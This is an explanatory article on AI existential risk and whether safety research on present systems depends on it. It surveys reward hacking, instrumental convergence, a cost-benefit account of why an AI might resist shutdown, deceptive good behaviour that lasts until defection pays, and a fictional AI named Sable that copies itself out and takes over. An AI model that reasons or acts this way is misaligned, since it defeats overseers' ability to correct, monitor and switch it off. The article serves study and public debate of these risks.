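# AI existential risk and whether safety work on present systems depends on it

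## The two questions in dispute

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Some researchers think this risk is large enough to act on (the existential-risk claim). Others think the outcome is so unlikely, or the scenarios so vague, that the risk should not guide research or law.

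A separate dispute is whether people must accept the existential-risk claim to think AI safety research is worth doing. AI safety research is research intended to prevent AI systems from causing harm. Systems already in use, such as self-driving cars, chatbots and medical classifiers, sometimes go wrong. According to the present-harm argument, the harm they cause justifies the research whether or not the existential-risk claim is true. People often confuse the two disputes, although an answer to one settles less about the other than it seems to.

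Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual tasks, and most versions of the existential-risk claim concern it. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* (2026) contrasts agents with systems that only answer questions, because agents have many more opportunities to do something their makers did not anticipate. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People define "doom" differently, so two people who give the same number may fear different things. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) uses the word for several paths to disaster, including people turning powerful AI into a weapon and systems escaping human control.

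Alignment means making an AI system try to do what its designers or users intend, though the term is less exact than it sounds. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, object that it suggests bringing two well-defined things into line, when people disagree about whether a system should follow someone's stated wishes or that person's interests, and about whose wishes count when they conflict. They are also wary of sorting worries into "short-term" and "long-term", since bias will persist for the foreseeable future and loss of control might do serious damage within a decade.

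### Necessary and sufficient reasons

A reason is sufficient if it justifies an action by itself, and necessary if the action is unjustified without it. A city council can justify requiring smoke alarms without believing that the whole city will burn, because kitchen fires also kill people. The belief in a city-wide fire is therefore not necessary. It is not quite sufficient either, since it supports smoke alarms only if they help to stop a fire of that size. Some precautions, such as clearing a firebreak between two districts, do depend on the risk of a larger fire.

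The existential-risk claim justifies safety work on present systems only with a further premise about carry-over, the extent to which a safety method developed on present systems still works on much more capable ones. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) gives two examples. Someone who studies how to supervise text-only models in order to make future systems safer must assume that the same supervision will work on other kinds of model. Someone who studies the inner workings of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, must assume that the findings will hold for whatever design comes next. The present-harm argument doesn't need that premise, but it does require that the harm be real and that research reduce it by enough to be worth the cost.

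Two yes-or-no questions give four possible positions.

| | Safety work on present systems needs the existential-risk claim | Safety work on present systems does not need it |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true** | The work is worth doing so far as it carries over to much more capable systems | The work is worth doing for present harm, and perhaps for future catastrophe as well |
| **The claim is false** | The work has little point | The work is worth doing for present harm alone |

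Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped to found modern AI, considers the replacement of humans by a smarter digital intelligence a greater threat than bias and discrimination, but he insists that these "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently" (quoted in Häggström 2024, *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*).

Oren Etzioni, a prominent sceptic about long-term AI risk, reaches the same practical conclusion. He welcomed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, as the work of "the right people asking the right questions". Meredith Whittaker, whom Häggström counts among the AI ethicists, calls existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". She is rejecting the claim of existential risk, not the ethicists' own concern with harm from present systems.

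Few people say outright both that the claim is true and that safety work depends on it, but the position follows from how part of the field describes itself. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, wrote in 2020 that the key concern behind the field was that humans might build agents much more intelligent than themselves, whose goals conflict with their own. If that is the motive, research on today's chatbots is justified only if its results also apply to those agents.

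It is harder to find anyone who thinks the claim is false and safety research therefore pointless. In an interview published by Conn (2016) in *Transcript*, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, told Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute that he knew researchers who left such matters to others but had met none who thought nobody should work on them. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worry about long-term AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. His comparison is an argument against acting on the existential-risk claim now, but it gives no reason to tolerate faults in present systems such as speech recognisers. The view that safety research is pointless because the claim is false probably appeals to people who have met AI safety only through talk of extinction.

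The grid is a simplification. Bristow and colleagues attribute much of the dispute to how likely each side thinks uncontrollable AI is, which is a matter of degree, and some of it to values. They say people who worry most about extinction tend to want the greatest benefit for the greatest number, including future generations, while people who work on bias tend to prioritize those who are already worst off. Two researchers could therefore agree on the probability of catastrophe and still disagree about what to fund.

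### Accidents without extreme scenarios

Amodei and colleagues, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, made the best-known early attempt to describe AI safety without assuming superintelligence. They focused on accidents, which they defined as unintended harmful behaviour that arises from poor design. They noted that public discussion had dwelt on extreme scenarios, and argued that invoking them is unnecessary for a productive discussion of accidents and can lead to imprecise speculation.

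*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* sorts accidents by where the design fails. Most of its examples involve reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The designer writes an objective function, a formula that scores the system's behaviour, and training pushes the system towards higher scores. The formula may be wrong, or it may be right but impractical to evaluate often. Even with a good formula, the system may cause accidents because of what it has not yet learned. The paper illustrates five such problems with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

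Suppose a robot is rewarded for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot will probably knock it over, which is a negative side effect. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but not for every object in every building. A more general remedy is to penalise change, say by the distance d(s_i, s_0) between the present state of the room, s_i, and its initial state, s_0. But the robot would then also resist changes that people make. A better baseline is the state the room would have reached if the robot had done nothing, though "nothing" is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box could cause harm.

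Reward hacking occurs when a system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can shut off its camera. If the designer instead rewards it for using cleaning supplies, because more cleaning uses more bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. The bleach example is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Amodei and colleagues cite a real case in which an evolutionary algorithm meant to produce a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby computer. They propose several defences, including a trip wire, which is a weakness that engineers plant on purpose so that they can stop any system that exploits it. Amodei and colleagues concede that a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trap and avoid it.

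The problem of scalable oversight arises because good supervision takes a lot of human time and effort. A cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones, and it could always get this right by asking every possible owner about every object, but so many questions would make it impractical to use. Researchers therefore want systems that learn what people want from a small number of checks. Amodei and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a system sees its reward in a random 10 per cent of training episodes, to test whether it learns nearly as well as one that sees the reward every time.

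A learning system also has to try things whose results it cannot predict, and some of these trials are very dangerous. A cleaning robot can try different ways of mopping, but it must not put a wet mop into an electrical socket. Research on this problem is called safe exploration. Engineers who train robot helicopters can add a rule that makes the helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such rules are enough when the dangers are few and known in advance. Nobody could list every danger for a system that runs a power grid, so researchers look for general methods, such as training the system in simulation or letting it experiment freely only in situations from which it can recover.

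Distributional shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those it meets in use. A cleaning robot trained on factory floors may use chemicals too harsh for an office, or try to wash the office pets with soap. Amodei and colleagues write p_0 for the distribution of training cases and p\* for the distribution of real cases. If the right answer y for a given input x is the same in both settings, so that p_0(y|x) = p\*(y|x), engineers can correct for the shift by weighting each training case by p\*(x)/p_0(x), which gives more influence to inputs that are more common in use than in training. The correction becomes very unreliable when the two distributions are far apart. Engineers also cannot test the assumption behind it, because they seldom have the right answers for cases in use. A system may then be confident and wrong. In the interview that Conn published, Amodei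 cited Google's photo software, which had labelled Black people as gorillas. He attributed this partly to training data that consisted largely of white faces, and said the software should have detected that the input was unfamiliar.

This agenda supports the present-harm argument by showing that researchers can state safety problems precisely, and propose experiments on them, without mentioning extinction. It is weaker evidence about how much harm the research would prevent. The robot is hypothetical, and Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that reward hacking might not occur in the relatively simple systems of 2016, or that engineers could correct it without much damage. They expected the problems to grow as systems became more autonomous and worked in more complicated surroundings. They considered small accidents "a very concrete threat" but found the risk of larger ones harder to gauge.

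Amodei did not rule out the extreme scenarios either. In the conversation that Conn presented, he told Baum that imagining the same problems in a system more powerful than humans leads to roughly the scenarios that worry Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). He said his disagreement with people who worked on those scenarios directly was tactical. He preferred problems he could test on real systems, and hoped the results would help people understand the later ones.

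### Two meanings of "AI safety"

Whether safety work needs the existential-risk claim depends partly on what counts as safety work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish two conceptions. Under the Safety Conception, AI safety is any work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, so research on biased hiring software and research on rogue superintelligence both qualify. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems. They find this narrower usage in how the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, describes itself, and in a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, who define "the AI safety problem" as a threat to the survival or control of the human species.

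Häggström also uses "AI safety" in the narrow sense. He assigns bias, deepfakes, privacy and AI's carbon footprint to a neighbouring field, AI ethics, without dismissing work on present harm. He therefore accepts that if existential risk is imaginary, there is a strong case for moving resources out of AI safety. He could agree with Harding and Kirk-Giannini on every fact about AI and still give the opposite answer on whether AI safety depends on the existential-risk claim.

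Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the broad conception is better, partly because they see the harms as continuous. A language model's hate speech and its instructions for a bomb both come from the text it learned from, so a definition that puts them in separate fields splits a single problem. They add that under the narrow conception, two teams could run similar experiments on a present model, but only the team that mentioned future systems could claim to be doing safety research. The narrow conception would also let companies profess concern for safety while resisting rules for the products they already sell.

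To the objection that the broad conception would leave too few resources for research on catastrophe, Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that such research would lose only its automatic priority and would keep whatever priority it earned by reducing harm. They suspect that it would not rank above other safety research. The definition does not determine how to divide the money, since a person with a high p(doom) could adopt the broad conception and still spend nearly all of it on catastrophe. Calling a project "safety research" does not show that it makes anyone safer, either. Even after people agree on the definition, they need evidence to determine whether research on systems in use prevents enough harm to be worth its cost.

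### September 2026

For most of its history, this argument took place among specialists. It reached a mass audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns general abilities from a large body of data. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) quotes him accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

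The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote. He put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's scalable oversight work, also backed Coxon, in a personal capacity, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026).

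Axios counted more than 110 million views of Coxon's post. Some readers took Hubinger's support for fear marketing ahead of a stock-market flotation, though Coxon himself had little to gain from one. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* (2026) reports that he told Axios he had left after four months, two months before any of his shares would vest. Part of the shock came from the way specialists talk. Axios explains that inside a laboratory, a p(doom) of 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas almost nobody outside would board an aeroplane at those odds.

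Amodei and Paul Christiano had helped frame AI safety around the example of a cleaning robot ten years earlier. Amodei was now chief executive of Anthropic. Christiano joined OpenAI's board that same week and wrote that he expected humans to permanently lose control of superintelligence if anyone built it without more robust alignment.

Both Coxon and Hubinger were warning about systems that do not yet exist. Hubinger wrote in a follow-up that he thought the risk from present models was low, and that he feared superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself (Hindustan Times, *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, 2026). Coxon made the same distinction on CNN. He said that there was no risk of extinction at the moment, and that the worst current models could do was hack into something and perhaps cause a lot of damage to infrastructure (International Business Times, *Former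 Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, 2026).

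## The theoretical arguments for and against existential risk

The case for existential risk rests mainly on an argument about how future AI systems would behave, since accident records cannot show whether Coxon and Hubinger are right about those systems. According to this argument, companies build systems that pursue goals very capably, but the goals differ from what people want. Nearly any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown. People then fail to correct the systems in time and permanently lose control. A critic has to refute only one of these steps to defeat the argument, but catastrophe could also happen in some other way.

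### Goals and power

Designers may fail to give a system the goal they had in mind. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) illustrates this with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. A cleaning robot that pours away bleach to raise its score is a smaller example of the same problem.

A wrong goal becomes more dangerous if the system also has reasons to stay in operation. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and Bostrom both argued that systems with very different final goals will tend to share some intermediate ones, which Bostrom called instrumental convergence. A system that designs drugs and a system that trades shares both fail if someone switches them off, and both probably do better with more money and computing power. Each also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because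 a system with a new goal would no longer pursue the old one.

A system can have a reason to resist shutdown without fearing death or disliking people. Suppose finishing a task is worth V to a system, and there is a probability p that someone will shut it down first. Preventing the shutdown is then worth pV. If prevention has a downside of c, which includes the risk that people catch the system trying, the system has a reason to resist whenever pV is greater than c. Good monitoring can remove that reason by raising c, and a short task with little at stake can remove it by lowering V. Training might also give the system a goal that includes accepting shutdown, in which case resistance would gain it nothing. Designers may therefore be able to counteract the pressure from instrumental convergence.

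Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explains in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) why power-seeking by an AI system worries him more than an ordinary malfunction. Such a system would work against people trying to stop it, perhaps with more intelligence than they have, whereas fallout from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. Carlsmith finds a popular analogy, that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans because humans are cleverer, suggestive but weak. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice and have never controlled them. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people choose how to train AI.

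### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith breaks the argument for existential risk into six premises about what happens by 2070. They concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power over people would let them do, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These requirements are weaker than superintelligence, because a system could meet them and still be worse than people at many things.

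He gave each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six gives the probability that all of them are true. The last two columns below replace his figures for alignment difficulty and disempowerment to show how much the result changes.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Two figures raised | Two figures lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build such systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | 65% | 65% |
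| Incentives: building them brings large rewards | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| Serious failure: systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Disempowerment: nearly all humans lose power for good | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| Catastrophe: this loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
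| **Product** | **5.1%** | **20.6%** | **0.3%** |

The feasibility figure is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. His main doubt about incentives is that collections of specialised programs might do the work without any system that plans. He finds alignment harder to judge. He expects it to be very difficult to build a system that wouldn't seek power under any conditions, but people need only one that doesn't seek power in the conditions it meets. He also expects ordinary testing to expose many faults. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be better aligned than it is, but only if it stood to gain from being deployed and nobody noticed the pretence.

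Carlsmith's figure for serious failure reflects his pessimism about competition. He expects less responsible organisations to use risky systems, and others to follow for fear of falling behind. Disempowering humanity would be a much larger step. A system that had done a trillion dollars of damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, would still need computers, money, and either automated factories or human workers, all while people were trying to stop it. Serious incidents might also lead to product recalls, new laws or international bans. Carlsmith points out that nuclear accidents helped reduce nuclear power use in countries such as the United States.

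The calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5 per cent. A reader who thinks alignment is much harder and recovery much less likely might raise both 40 per cent figures to 80 per cent, which quadruples the result to about 21 per cent. A reader who lowers both to 10 per cent gets 0.3 per cent. Their results differ by a factor of 64, even though they agree about when the systems will arrive and how profitable they will be to build.

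When Carlsmith tried low and high figures throughout, his estimate of the total risk ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood. He also acknowledged that the people he talks to most about the subject are mostly people who already worry about it.

Some critics think that multiplying the probabilities of several premises biases the estimate downward. People hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so each extra premise tends to lower the product. They may also forget that the later premises would look more likely if the early ones came true. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith asks how humanity might avoid catastrophe, rather than how it might reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. Reaching that state probably takes several steps too, and multiplying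 their probabilities would make safety look improbable. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises and again got about 5 per cent. He conceded that the check was weak because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

A group of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, later assessed the same premises. They put the overall risk at 1 per cent, as Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, but their median figures for the separate premises multiply to only about 0.2 per cent. Part of the gap may arise because the product of several medians need not equal the median of the products. Even so, a fivefold gap is a good reason not to give much weight to the difference between, say, 3 and 5 per cent.

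In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his own estimate to above 10 per cent. In 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models, and wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. We cannot tell from the later figure which of his six premises he changed his mind about, because it has no 2070 deadline and isn't calculated from those premises.

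### The stronger case

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the danger is far greater. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and knowledge like today's, every human will die. They want an international treaty to halt any research that could produce one.

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out the argument for existential risk. Engineers don't design a large AI model line by line. They run a training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers how the model will behave. Training a system to succeed also makes it act as though it wants things, much as a chess engine protects its queen, but it may not want what its makers intended. Evolution, for example, favoured humans who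 survived and reproduced, and humans ended up craving ice cream. On this view, a superintelligence with similarly strange aims would have little use for people and would win any conflict with them, because it could think thousands of times faster, copy itself in minutes and use science that nobody yet knows.

In Carlsmith's terms, Yudkowsky and Soares treat the last four premises as close to certain once someone builds a superintelligence. If those four were certain, Carlsmith's figures for feasibility and incentives would put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 52 per cent. *The Problem*, a shorter online statement of the strong case, also warns that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal, but says that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert catastrophe.

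Kraus doubts that Yudkowsky and Soares's book establishes how hard alignment is. They compare it to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computer systems, where a small mistake can be fatal or impossible to repair. Kraus replies that superintelligence would be developed from fairly harmless chat assistants, and that nobody was supervising evolution, whereas AI engineers can pause training, test the system and change it.

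Researchers can also use AI systems to help with alignment research, which Kraus thinks may be the best reason for hope. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell a correct solution from a wrong one. Kraus finds it hard to rule out systems that are clever enough to be useful but not murderous. Carlsmith partly agrees with both sides. In his 2025 essay he wrote that the best available plan is either to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem, and he considers that plan nowhere near good enough.

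It is also unclear whether a misaligned system would defeat humanity. The book imagines an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the Earth with power plants. Kraus points out that people could strengthen their defences at each obstacle Sable overcomes. AI companies could guard their models better, laboratories could screen what they make, and cheap language models could watch more powerful ones for signs of plotting. Billions of other AI systems might also exist by then. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to collude with one another and exclude humans, but that follows only if people have failed to align nearly all of them.

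Much of the disagreement is about what happens before superintelligence. The book's story has no serious safety testing or meaningful regulation, which Kraus finds implausible. He thinks engineers might use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that methods that work on a system too weak to kill everyone may fail on one that could, much as tests on Earth may not show how a spacecraft will behave near Mars. Kraus objects that they never make clear why the difference between the two systems should be so sharp. If abilities rise gradually, engineers will see many small failures before they face a fatal one, whereas a sudden jump would give them much less to learn from.

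### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh would call Sable's takeover a decisive risk. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) she contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, security breaches, surveillance and economic disruption build up and make one another worse. They weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes irreversible collapse.

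AI could raise existential risk by damaging institutions, even if no AI system tried to take over. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a disaster from which civilisation never recovers is 0.01 per cent a year, or about 1 per cent over a century. If that damage raised the yearly chance to 0.1 per cent, the chance over a century would be about 9.5 per cent.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes some of the ways current and near-term AI could add to existential risk. It uses the philosopher Toby Ord's term "risk factor" for anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe without being one itself, such as a war between great powers. Rivalry over AI could make such a war more likely and discourage governments from cooperating on other dangers. Large technology companies can already put pressure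 on states, as Facebook did in 2021 when it restricted Australian news outlets during a dispute over a proposed law that would have made it pay for their content. Automated surveillance gives governments more power over their citizens, which in the extreme could help entrench a dictatorship.

The accumulative case has the clear advantage of needing neither superintelligence nor instrumental convergence, so someone who finds power-seeking machines far-fetched could still accept it. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer a hypothesis and a map of possible causes without estimating how much AI adds to the total risk. They also deliberately leave out the ways AI might reduce other dangers, for instance by helping people respond to them, so their account cannot show whether the net effect is bad. The damage must also be permanent to count as existential, and societies have recovered from a great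 deal of propaganda, surveillance and economic disruption.

### Whether intelligence would explode

A fast takeover is easiest to imagine if AI improves itself. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine smarter than people could design an even better one, which could do the same, until human intelligence was far behind. People call this an intelligence explosion, or a singularity.

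The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the growth assumptions behind this idea in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances. The semiconductor industry has kept doubling chip density, but by the 2010s each doubling took about eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Progress can also stall at its slowest step, such as building a factory or running an experiment, however fast everything else becomes. In fields such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in performance.

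Economists have long shared his doubts. Models of explosive growth were never popular with them, according to *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), partly because there was little evidence for such models and partly because they worked only without diminishing returns. The computer scientist Toby Walsh made a similar objection in 2016. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) recounts that he also questioned why human-level intelligence should be the threshold for rapid self-improvement.

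*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives exact conditions for an intelligence explosion in an idealised case. Let the nth round of self-improvement take time T_n and add ΔA_n to a system's ability A. Ability becomes infinite in a finite time if and only if the times T_n add up to a finite total while the gains ΔA_n add up to infinity. Gains can therefore shrink from round to round without preventing an explosion. If each round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n, both conditions hold, but the total time is about a hundred years, which is too slow for a sudden takeover. If each round takes 1/n years instead, the total time is infinite and no explosion occurs.

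Thorstad's objections bear on both conditions, since each round would yield smaller gains as ideas became harder to find and would take longer if experiments were slow. But growth could be dangerous without being infinite, because an AI system could outgrow human control during a burst that later levelled off. Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to automate AI research, which would supply more researchers while ideas became harder to find. Nobody can say from theory alone which effect would be stronger.

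Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, tried to quantify the bottleneck in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) by simulating an agent that repeatedly chooses a hypothesis to test. With probability β it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses is productive, the chance of picking a productive one is β + (1 − β)r. When r is 0.1, a perfect chooser (β = 1) is about 5.3 times as likely to pick a productive hypothesis as an ordinary one (β = 0.1), and this ratio never exceeds 10, however rare productive hypotheses become. Each test takes the same time whichever agent runs it. When tests took 100 times as long, to represent physical experiments, even the perfect chooser needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in the digital setting.

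The ceiling of 10 follows from how Luuk defines intelligence. His agents can choose among tests but cannot invent quicker or more informative ones. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to do that by running simulations, extracting more from existing data and using its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is much weaker in purely digital work, which includes a lot of AI research. His model therefore gives a better reason to doubt that an AI could invent new weapons within days than to doubt that it could quickly improve software.

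Even if Thorstad's objections are entirely correct, they refute only part of the existential-risk claim. Carlsmith relies less on self-improvement than earlier authors did, and his argument still works if AI improves gradually, though with lower probabilities. Slower growth mainly affects the disempowerment premise, because it gives people more time to notice failures and respond.

### AI as a normal technology

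Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think people will have plenty of time to adapt to AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and expect its main effects to take decades. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slow for similar reasons, especially in medicine and other fields where mistakes can do serious harm.

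They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a clever system can do great damage only if it has the means to act, and that people decide how much access to give it. In their view, a company would not put a system in charge of important decisions until it had proved reliable in less important ones, so a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail long before it controlled anything important. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative and favour familiar safeguards such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes, along with policies that help society recover from accidents of any kind.

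This is a strong reply to stories in which a newly built machine conquers the world, because those stories skip the years when people would be testing it and finding its faults. It is less convincing against a system that understands its situation. Carlsmith points out that such a system might behave well for years after deployment because misbehaving would not yet be worth the risk of being caught. Good performance on small tasks would then be poor evidence of how it would behave on large ones. He also notes that safe methods may cost more or make a system less capable, which puts careful companies at a disadvantage. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires nearly everyone with a powerful system to be reasonably careful, while Carlsmith's requires only that some be reckless.

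Still, Carlsmith acknowledges that the deception he describes requires a system that cares about the distant future and expects to gain from waiting, and that people will probably be looking for it. Tests of current models provide more direct evidence about such deception than any analogy with electricity.

### Whether AI could kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research institute, examined whether AI could wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or geoengineering (deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate). In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they reported that they could not describe a scenario in which extinction was certain, but could not rule extinction out either.

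Humans are numerous and widely scattered, which makes them hard to exterminate. A RAND team thought that even a full nuclear exchange would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people would leave 800,000, some in remote places. Geoengineering might be a greater threat, since some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, but someone would have to produce them in enormous quantities. To cause extinction, an AI would need to have that as its goal, gain control of physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping, and keep running after its human maintainers were dead. All this would probably take long enough for people to notice and respond.

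The study is useful because it examines particular weapons and quantities rather than a vague threat. It makes quick, accidental extinction look unlikely. But existential risk also includes permanent disempowerment, which can happen without any deaths. Carlsmith thinks a power-seeking system might rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that human analysts cannot list the strategies of a mind much cleverer than their own. They may be right, but the argument is awkward to rely on because it would count equally against any reassuring study, however good.

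### Human frailty and checkpoints

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct two objections that often appear in the press but seldom in academic journals. According to one, which they call the argument from human frailty, AI is dangerous only in combination with human faults such as carelessness, greed or too much faith in the technology. Society already has good reasons to correct those faults, so it need not spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

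Swoboda and colleagues agree that reducing human error would reduce many risks from AI, but not that the conclusion follows. A society can work on both problems, and it may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which human faults matter most. They also suggest that several research groups could each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when others combined their results. A defender might answer that combining them carelessly is also a human fault, but if every technological accident counts as human frailty, the argument amounts to advising people to make fewer mistakes.

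The other objection is that people will have many chances to stop. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and co-authors argued in 2023 that until the whole economy was automated, an AI would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and so would have strong reason to keep them alive. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested that people would notice an AI trying to kill them and turn off the computers, though he has since become more worried.

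Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints would work once a superintelligence exists, because it would by definition be better than people at planning and persuasion. It could probably make money on financial markets or manipulate people into giving it what it needed. This argument assumes the most extreme kind of system. Carlsmith warns against treating "better than human" as "able to do anything", and his premises cover many systems that people might still be able to switch off. Luuk's simulation also gives some support to checkpoints. When ten of the steps in a digital setting required slow authorisation, the advantage of a near-perfect agent over an ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. However, the simulated agents had no way to trick or bypass whoever gave the authorisation, which is what Swoboda and colleagues expect a superintelligence to do.

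Checkpoints before superintelligence are more promising, and people who fear extinction want to use them too. The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would make Pinker's advice legally binding. They disagree with him about whether governments and companies will stop when they could gain money or military advantage by continuing.

### What evidence could settle

Some critics complain that nothing could falsify the existential-risk claim. If a model misbehaves, believers count this as evidence of danger, and if it behaves well, they can say that it is hiding its aims or is still too weak to act on them.

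The complaint that a theory of AI risk can't be tested is fair if its supporters weaken its predictions until they match its rival's. Suppose someone gives a 50 per cent chance to the theory that capable AI agents commonly seek power. The theory predicts a 90 per cent chance of clear incidents by a certain date, and its rival predicts 30 per cent. If the date passes without incidents, the person's confidence should fall to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.70), or 12.5 per cent. But if the person adds that power-seeking systems would hide until they were sure of winning, and so lowers the theory's prediction to 30 per cent, the absence of incidents should leave their confidence unchanged, because both theories now make the same prediction.

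Carlsmith's version makes predictions. He chose 2070 partly so that he and many of his readers could expect to see the claims "falsified or confirmed". Yudkowsky and Soares's version is harder to check in advance, because it concerns the first system strong enough to defeat humanity. Somebody could refute it by building a superintelligence that left everyone alive, but trying to do so would risk human extinction if the argument is right.

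Evidence can settle some of Carlsmith's six premises fairly directly. People will find out whether anyone can build the systems he describes. The incentives to build them are already partly visible, since companies are competing to build agents that act with less supervision. A trillion dollars of damage would be easy to detect, although investigators might disagree about whether the system had sought power or merely malfunctioned.

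Researchers can only partly test how difficult alignment is. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks Carlsmith's argument into more specific claims, including that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use, and that some capable, misaligned ones will seek power. Researchers can look for both in present models, but they can draw conclusions about much stronger systems only by assuming that the results carry over. Evidence on disempowerment is even more indirect, because conclusive proof would come too late to be useful. Smaller failures would provide some evidence by showing how quickly people detect and contain them. If an incident also prompted reforms, it would make serious failure look more likely but permanent disempowerment less likely.

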